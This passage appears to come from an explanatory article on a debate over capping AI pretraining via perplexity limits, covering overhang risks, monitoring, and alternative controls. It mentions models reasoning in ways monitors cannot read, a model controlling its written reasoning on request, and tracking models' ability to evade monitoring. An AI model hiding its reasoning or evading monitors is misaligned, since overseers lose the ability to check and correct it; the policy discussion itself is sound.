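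Pachocki, by contrast, is concerned that stronger pretraining lets models do more reasoning that monitors cannot read. Kaplan accepts that this is a real drawback, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. But he expects stronger pretraining to also improve the AI systems that monitor other models, and on balance he considers it riskier to cap pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted. Nobody has published a direct test, which would compare two models with the same capability score, one with strong pretraining and little reinforcement learning and the other with the reverse, to see which behaves better and which is easier to monitor.

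A cap would also let companies keep discovering better training methods without using them in a large model. Larsen and colleagues call this build-up an overhang. If the companies later lifted the cap, or one of them broke it, they could apply all the improvements at once and catch up quickly. Thieves could also steal the methods and pass them to a developer that had never agreed to the cap. The group still thinks the delay would be useful unless the harm from the later burst of progress outweighed the benefit of the extra time. It also proposes limiting research on pretraining methods.

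### A gauge or a cap

Much of the disagreement disappears if companies publish perplexity only to track progress. Mowshowitz argues that the figures need not be comparable between companies at first, because the most useful information is how each company's models change over time. A consistent error in the unit or the choice of text matters little for that comparison, and a company with no limit to avoid has little reason to inflate its losses. Companies would still need to publish a capability index alongside perplexity, because loss alone would not have shown most of the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

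Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. He would also track finished models' general ability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how far they speed up AI research. Independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's would test models before release. He also supports a waiting period between finishing a new model and using it to develop stronger ones.

A measure used to enforce a cap must be more reliable, since an error could stop the wrong company or let a dangerous model through. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, prefers limiting the computing power that companies devote to AI research, or delaying their use of new models. He points out that a cap on pretraining would allow unlimited later training, and that nobody has a good way to tell when it would be safe to resume.

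Larsen and colleagues agree that other methods would be better. They think it plausible that later training alone could turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build more capable systems despite the cap. They still favour a perplexity limit enforced by a third party, because companies that had accepted one shared standard could then add limits on later training.
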